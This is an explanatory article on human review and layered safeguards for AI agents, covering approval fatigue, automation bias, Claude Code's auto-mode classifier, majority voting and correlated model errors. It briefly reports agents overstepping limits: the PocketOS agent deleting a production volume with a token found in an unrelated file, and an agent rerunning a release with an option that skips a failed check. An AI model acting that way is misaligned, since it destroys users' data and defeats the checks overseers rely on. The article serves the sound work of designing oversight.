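| Kind of review | What the person sees | Time to decide | Can she still stop the action? |
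|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | An outline of the intended changes | Minutes or more, since no work has started | Yes, but the agent may later depart from the plan |
| Approving single actions | One command or message, with little context | Often seconds, because the agent is waiting | Yes |
| Reviewing finished work | The whole change and its test results | Hours or days | She can stop the release, but not what the agent has already done elsewhere |
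| Auditing a sample | Logs and results of past work | As long as she likes | No, but she can prevent repeats |
| Answering a question | Whatever the agent chose to include | Until she replies | Yes, if the agent waits for the answer |

Approving a plan would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent improvised the deletion partway through its task. A harness can reduce this risk by requiring new approval for any action outside the approved plan.

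Audits are best at finding repeated mistakes. Suppose an auditor checks a random 5% of an agent's actions and recognises every mistake she sees. She has a 92% chance of finding a mistake that the agent made 50 times, but only a 5% chance of finding one that it made once.

Any of these reviews reduces damage only if the reviewer can tell a correct action from a wrong one, has time to look, is willing to refuse, and responds before the action takes effect. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer stops about 41% (0.8⁴) of harmful actions.

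### Telling right from wrong

Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that companies automate a process because a computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer's work. She called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can know which of the computer's decisions to accept.

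Human review of an agent's work is sometimes possible. Checking that a reservation exists is easier than finding a suitable flight, and the user knows things the agent doesn't, such as what she meant by her request. But a reviewer sees the agent's answer before she has formed her own, which can affect her judgement.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of X-rays that the radiologists rated correctly:

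| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. The experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change, though each group made only 30 of these ratings.

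Experience therefore helps, but automation can erode it. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only monitored a process for years may be a novice when required to take over. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Programmers who mostly approve code written by agents could face the same problem.

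Asking the agent to justify its work may not help the reviewer much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An approval request should therefore contain facts that the harness looked up itself. For example, "This volume holds the production database and its backups" is more useful than the agent's assurance that deleting it is safe.

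### Having time

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is added. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

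The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, roughly nine times as many went without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Apparently her capacity for careful review stayed the same and she approved the extra ones quickly.

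This did not visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews may not have caught much, but He and colleagues warn that reversals look rarer as the total number of changes grows, and that these measures miss many defects. The billing mistake, for instance, would not have appeared in either measure until customers complained.

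When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month at this company, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from AI developers. The human review rate was about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI and typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. These findings suggest that the shortage of review depends more on who submits the work, and how much they submit, than on whether AI wrote it.

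*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in other open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI went through without an explicit review. Those from people with no established responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. The opposite was true of pull requests written without AI.

### Being willing to refuse

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful.

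Anthropic commissioned a study to find out whether people notice harmful requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline usually called *approval fatigue*.

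The testers had less to lose than they would in their own projects, so real users may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because the study supported a product change, but the difference between 13.6% and adequate protection is too large for modest biases to explain.

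Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences, such as wanting a simpler design, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how well users catch harmful plans. But it does suggest that people read them. Users see a plan once, before any work starts, and can understand it without reconstructing what the agent was doing.

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally replacing a real request with a fake dangerous one that has no effect if approved. It should tell them that such tests exist. Bainbridge warned against making an automatic system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

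### Acting before the effect

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. A *turn* is the agent's work between one user message and the next stop.

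Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every action to stepping in when needed. The data fit that explanation, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So people do steer agents by interrupting them, but the figures don't show how often they stop something harmful.

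Watching an agent works best against mistakes that develop slowly, such as rebuilding the wrong part of a program, and is nearly useless against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Bainbridge noted that plant operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation. She concluded that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

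She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. The longest turns in Claude Code exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026. An agent that runs that long needs alarms or approval gates for dangerous actions, and a gated action should stay blocked if nobody answers.

### Reviewing only the riskiest actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and one person has five hours a day to review them. If she reviews every action, she has 18 seconds for each. Suppose she catches 40% of the harmful ones at that pace. She then stops 4 of the 10.

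Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and she examines only the top 50, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. She has six minutes for each and catches 90% of the harmful ones she sees, so she stops about 7. The result depends heavily on the ranking:

| What she reviews | Harmful actions she sees | Share she catches | Harmful actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 10 | 40% | 4 |
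| Top 50 from a good ranking | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Top 50 from a poor ranking | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 50 actions at random | 0.5 on average | 90% | 0.45 |

Ranked review stops more harmful actions only if the top 50 actions include at least 5 of the 10 harmful ones. The reviewer cannot catch any that the ranking leaves out of the top 50, however careful she is.

The ranking also has to account for severity. Suppose the 8 harmful actions in the top 50 would each cost $100, and the 2 ranked lower would each cost $10,000. Ranked review prevents an average of $720 of damage a day, while reviewing everything prevents $8,320, even though it stops fewer harmful actions. Ranking by expected loss would be more likely to put the two expensive actions near the top.

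The 90% in the example is an assumption, and ranking the actions may change how people judge them. Harmful actions make up 1% of the day's work but 16% of the top 50. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that a similar increase in the share of cancer cases could unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling something abnormal.

When reviewers see everything with the risky items marked, they can miss problems the system failed to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists found 71% of cancers but only 39% of those the AI had failed to flag. They also spent less time looking at those cases.

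To find out what the ranking misses, someone has to examine a random sample of the remaining 950 actions. This is slow when harm is rare. If 2 of the 950 are harmful, an auditor who checks 20 a day and recognises every mistake will find one about every 24 days.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also decide for itself which actions a person should see. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to seek approval before acting (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

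A harness can escalate actions according to the agent's stated confidence if that confidence tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a well-calibrated agent can report the same confidence on every task. When confidence does separate right from wrong, calibration helps the harness decide where to set the threshold. Let *q* be the agent's confidence, *s* the loss from a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches and *h* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if

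(1 − q) × s × c > h

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches half of the mistakes. For a $50 refund at 90% confidence, a review prevents an average loss of $2.50, so the harness should let the refund through. For a $50,000 payment at 99.9% confidence, a review prevents an average loss of $25, so a person should look at the payment. The second calculation is less trustworthy, because it would take thousands of similar payments to confirm that the true accuracy is 99.9% and not 99%.

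An agent can be confident in a mistake when it lacks the information that would expose it. The billing agent never saw the file that would have shown its edit was wrong, so it could have been confident in that edit. Planted text can also make an agent confident in an attacker's instructions. Reviews required by the severity of an action should therefore go ahead even when the agent is confident, though low confidence is a good reason to add a review.

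### Replacing routine approvals

Claude Code's *auto mode* gives most approval decisions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and blocks anything doubtful.
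3. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the action again with written reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow a dangerous action.

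On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If both rates held for the 1,000 daily actions in the example, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly block about 4 harmless ones.

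The best argument for automatic approval is that people do badly at routine approvals. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as under manual approval.

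Many users also skip manual approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. For these users, the classifier adds review where there was none.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. The harm was also graded by a model.

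One argument against automatic approval is that the classifier is weakest at judging whether the user has agreed to an action, which the user knows better than anyone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) knows whether she also wants it to overwrite the project's history.

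The study's testers may also be a poor guide to what a careful expert can do in her own system. Anthropic itself writes that auto mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, which it still recommends. Attackers can keep trying until they find something the classifier allows. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

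These arguments support automating routine approvals and requiring a person's approval only for the few actions that could do serious, lasting damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed only irreversible actions would make eight decisions per 1,000 actions and could spend several minutes on each. The agent should not decide which actions need approval, since the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment.

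## Repetition, voting and safeguards that fail together

A harness could send each risky action to both a classifier and a person. Anthropic's study with paid testers gives a rough idea of what the person would add. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they refused only 6. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

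*Redundancy* means using several parts to do a job that one part could do. It can turn unreliable parts into a reliable system, but only to the extent that the parts make different mistakes.

### Majority votes

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts, provided that each part's error rate is low enough and the errors are sufficiently independent. The simplest version uses three copies of a part and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least two copies are:

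P(majority wrong) = 3e² − 2e³

If three copies vote and their errors are independent, an error rate of 1% per copy becomes 0.03% for the majority. An error rate of 40% only falls to 35%, and one of 60% rises to 65%, because the majority gives the more likely answer more often than a single copy does.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to a language model solving the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the pⁿ formula, even a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has practically no chance of getting them all right.

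Their system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. The harness starts a new query that contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history.
2. The model responds with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The harness discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. It collects responses as votes until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
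5. It passes the winning position to the next query.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that puts the wrong answer ahead by k. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that puts the right answer ahead by k, and this sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins a given step with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For *s* steps in a row:

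P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For 1,048,575 steps and a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 5.1 |

At this accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system handle about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success. The number of votes per step therefore grows only logarithmically with the task's length.

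Voting is also why each query covers a single move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would write out 1,000 moves in a row correctly about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting two matching answers would take a very long time.

Before the full run, the team tested several models on a sample of the moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, because it would be the cheapest of the commercial models for the whole task. Its error rate was low enough for k = 3 to give at least a 95% chance of success. MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

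Most moves needed three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. The harness describes each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last. At this point, one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and chose the wrong move. These responses also put the moved disk in two different places, so they counted as two answers. If they had all agreed, the right answer might have lost.

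Discarding suspicious responses helped mainly with moves like this one. Roughly 1 in 1,000 responses of up to about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 longer responses. Long responses were rare, so removing them barely changed the average accuracy. But removing long and badly formatted responses reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the moves that voting handles worst.

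### What the puzzle supplied

The puzzle gave MAKER several advantages that most work does not offer. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to follow it. The steps were clear and nearly identical, and each had one right answer, so the harness could compare answers exactly. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the model's accuracy and choose k before paying for the full run.

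The billing repair has almost none of these features. Nobody can list its steps in advance, and two correct edits may not have a line in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would make its own mistakes. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without errors, and they present the puzzle as a test of whether language models can carry out very long tasks.

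They also tried a more general version, in which models vote on how to divide a problem as well as on the answers to its parts. With gpt-4.1-mini, this version solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards less tidy tasks, though multiplication still has exact answers.

No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the million-move run. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places. As in the million-move run, the model was given the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The paper compared voting with its own method, also called LEAD. When votes disagree, this method has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, and then counts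 the predictions for the current move.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Success with voting (k = 3) | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 failed every time with 15 checkers per side but nearly always succeeded with 16, a difference that the length of the task cannot explain. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Voting makes such errors more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, a single response is right 40% of the time. If the model is sampled until one answer leads by k votes, the chance of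 choosing the right answer falls to 23% with k = 3 and to less than 2% with k = 10.

The most common mistake on these moves was miscounting. When the board contained a long block of red checkers, o4-mini tended to write one too few. Discarding any response with the wrong number of checkers would have caught this. MAKER included a similar check, which required all 20 disks to appear exactly once, but Pushkin and Abbé tested the voting without one, so the complete MAKER method might have done better. LEAD worked without such a check, but with o4-mini it used four to five times as many tokens as voting.

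Different models had trouble with mostly different moves. This suggests that a vote among several models could work where repeated votes from one model fail, if the same holds for other tasks.

### Separately written programs

Copies of a physical part often fail at different times because each wears out separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software faults come from the design instead. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same purpose and the system takes a majority vote of the results.

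In the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

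The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, about ten times the 126 expected if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers made the same mistake when detecting whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities shared faults, so similar teaching does not explain the result.

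Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the random mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. In that case, testing makes each program more reliable, but a larger share of its remaining faults also appears in the other programs.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded only that voting might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it was useless.

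*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of the million inputs, 429 caused more than one program to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The shared failures came from a small number of bugs, many of them in code for difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

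Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844, or about two-thirds, had no observed failures. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is more than the average for a single program. Presumably, at least two of the three programs in those groups had the same bug.

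*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

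### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated errors* are errors that occur together more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

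Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Two strong models can have fewer mistakes in common than two weak ones because they make fewer mistakes overall. But when one strong model is wrong, the other is more likely to give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

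Correlated errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research put the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one of the 15 models in the paper was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of what the models know, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about as often.

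Correlated errors distort scores when one model grades another. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the judge marked an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own, so it accepted every wrong answer that the two models shared. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. The judge also rejected right answers to questions it got wrong, so it could underrate a model better than itself.

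A judge that runs the program or looks up the facts has evidence beyond its own opinion and should share fewer errors with the agent. In the harness with a planner, generator and evaluator, for example, the evaluator used the same kind of model as the generator, but it could still click a button and find that it did nothing.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company uses three checks, and each misses 10% of an agent's errors. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of errors escape every check for the same reason, at least 5% get through, which is at least fifty times as many as with independent misses.

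The table assumes that each check still misses 10% of all errors and that misses without a shared cause are independent.

| Errors that escape every check for a shared reason | Get past one check | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If a shared cause makes every check miss the same 5% of errors, adding a fourth and fifth check achieves almost nothing, while reducing that share to 1% removes nearly four-fifths of the errors that get past three checks. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and the system repairs every error it catches. With three independent checks, the agent completes a 1,000-step job 99% of the time, but with the 5% shared cause it does so only 61% of the time.

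The faulty billing edit shows how several checks can fail for the same reason. The tests covered only monthly plans. If a second model had read the edit, it would probably have received the same bug report and files, which did not mention yearly subscribers. A programmer who saw that the tests had passed and the second model had approved the edit might have read it less carefully. All three checks would have missed the mistake because none of them used information about yearly plans. Comparing the month's total charges with the previous month's could have revealed it, because that check uses different information.

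Safeguards can also depend on the same account, server or storage, as PocketOS's backups did.

Planted mistakes can reveal shared causes too, if the company counts how many get past every check. If 5% of mistakes of that kind escape all three, a test with 100 planted mistakes has a 99.4% chance of revealing at least one. Confirming that no more than 0.1% escape would take about 3,000 planted mistakes with none getting through. For life-critical software, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot establish independence, because the required failure rates are too low to measure.

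### Theories of accidents

In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason developed an influential account of how accidents get past several layers of defence. His account, now called the Swiss cheese model, pictures each defence as a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, such as a pilot pressing the wrong button. Others come from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as poor training or a badly designed control panel.

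One management decision can create latent conditions that weaken several defences. The holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model can therefore share a cause, and another slice may not help, although the picture can suggest that the holes move independently. At PocketOS, the agent's request to delete the volume was the active failure. The latent conditions included a token with too much power, deletion without a delay and backups on the same volume.

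The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about adding defences. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody expects and one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Safety devices can make such systems more complex. One of his examples is the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, when a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. He also argued that safety devices may lead people to take more risk, for example by sailing faster in fog because the ship has radar.

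Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy adds components that can fail. If a single program fails on 0.07% of inputs, adding a voting system that fails 0.1% of the time makes the system less reliable, even if voting corrects every mistake in the programs.

Leveson later raised a broader objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, and an extra copy of the software would have shut down the engines too. Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling how the parts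 of a system interact, including the people who run it.

Agents' safeguards can interact in the same way. When a rollback led an agent to repeat a $500 transfer, the loss came from the interaction between the harness, which had restored the checkpoint correctly, and the bank, which had carried out two valid requests.

These objections do not show that extra layers usually do harm. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting reduced failures by two-thirds on average, even though the errors were correlated. Perrow's theory is hard to test, because it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after an accident. There is little evidence yet of how often agents' safeguards cause failures and how often they prevent them.

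The theories are more useful for comparing safeguards. A second model that reads the same edit leaves the process as tightly coupled as before and may miss the same mistakes as the first. A delay before deletion loosens the coupling, and it can prevent a wrong deletion that every earlier check missed, as long as someone notices in time.

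## Choosing safeguards for a particular deployment

A two-day delay before deleting a storage volume inconveniences almost nobody. The same delay on every refund would keep thousands of customers waiting for their money. Which safeguards are worth having depends on the action, so a company can choose them one action at a time:

1. List every action the agent can take, including those nobody expects it to take.
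2. Estimate how often the agent will get each one wrong.
3. Estimate the cost of a typical mistake and of the worst plausible one.
4. Work out how soon a person or a check would notice the mistake.
5. Find out how long the company has to reverse it.
6. Choose safeguards that fit the answers, and estimate the loss that remains.

The list should separate actions by their effects, because one tool, such as a command line, can both show the contents of a folder and delete a database. Anthropic describes an agent whose command to release a program failed an automatic check. The agent then repeated the command with an option that skips the check. The list should therefore include releasing a program without the check as a separate action with its own safeguards.

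How quickly someone must notice a mistake depends on how long it can be reversed. If a shop can cancel a refund for two days but reviews refunds only at the end of the month, it will find most mistaken refunds too late to cancel them. The shop can review refunds sooner or hold the money longer.

### Four common actions

These are typical answers, and a particular company's may differ:

| | Reading a file | Editing code | Sending an email | Moving money |
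|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it goes wrong | Often, but usually harmlessly | Often | Occasionally | Occasionally |
| Worst plausible result | The agent finds a password or planted instructions | A serious fault reaches customers | Private data reaches a stranger | A large sum goes to the wrong person |
| When someone notices | Perhaps never | Within minutes, if a test covers the mistake | When the recipient replies, if at all | When someone compares payments with orders |
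| Time to reverse it | Nothing to reverse | Until release | None | Until the payment is final |
| Main safeguards | A sandbox with only the task's files | Tests, checkpoints and review before release | A fixed list of recipients, an outbox and approval for outsiders | Idempotency keys, caps, a holding period and approval of large sums |

Reading a file changes nothing, so requiring approval for every read would waste reviewers' attention. But the PocketOS agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. The best protection is to prevent the agent from reading files that contain tokens.

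Code edits often go wrong, but they are easy to manage because tests find many of the mistakes and restoring a checkpoint can undo them. An email may go wrong less often but still need stricter control because nobody can take it back. Payments vary in size, so a company can let the agent make small ones freely and stop it before large ones.

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. It makes 200 ordinary errors that cost $80 each and 10 extreme errors that cost $5,000 each. The monthly loss is

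200 × $80 + 10 × $5,000 = $66,000

About 5% of the errors are extreme, but they cause 76% of the loss. A model that makes half as many errors of each kind would reduce the loss to $33,000.

The shop could instead keep its model and add two safeguards. A person approves every refund above a cap and stops 9 of the 10 extreme errors. The shop also holds each refund for a few days before paying it, which lets it recover 60% of what would otherwise be lost:

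(200 × $80 + 1 × $5,000) × 0.4 = $8,400

If 500 requests a month exceed the cap and each review costs $10, the reviews add $5,000. The total is $13,400, less than half the loss with the better model.

This result depends on several guesses. The table changes them and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | Original model with safeguards | Better model without them |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $13,400 | $33,000 |
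| The reviewer stops 1 extreme error in 10 | $29,400 | $33,000 |
| The holding period recovers nothing | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| Both of these | $66,000 | $33,000 |
| The agent makes only 1 extreme error a month | $11,600 | $10,500 |

Even if either safeguard failed almost completely, the shop would still lose less than with the better model. The comparison depends more on the number of extreme errors. With one a month instead of ten, the better model becomes slightly cheaper, and the holding period alone would cost less than either option, at $8,400. The shop may not know which case it is in. Even if extreme errors occur in one request out of 1,000, a trial of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

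With the holding period in place, the reviewer has to stop at least three of the ten extreme errors for the reviews to save more than they cost. Anthropic's paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, would not have met that standard. A refund reviewer has an easier job, since she can compare the amount with the order and sees only about 25 requests a working day.

The 60% recovery rate is probably the weakest guess. A customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain, so a holding period achieves little unless someone or something checks the refunds during that time. When the reviewer stops nine extreme errors, the holding period saves another $12,600 a month, or $1.26 per request. If the delay costs more than that in complaints and lost customers, the shop should hold only the larger refunds.

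A better model is worth much less to the shop if both safeguards are already in place. Adding the model would then reduce the monthly cost from $13,400 to $9,200, so the shop should pay at most $4,200 a month extra for it. Without the safeguards, the same model would be worth up to $33,000.

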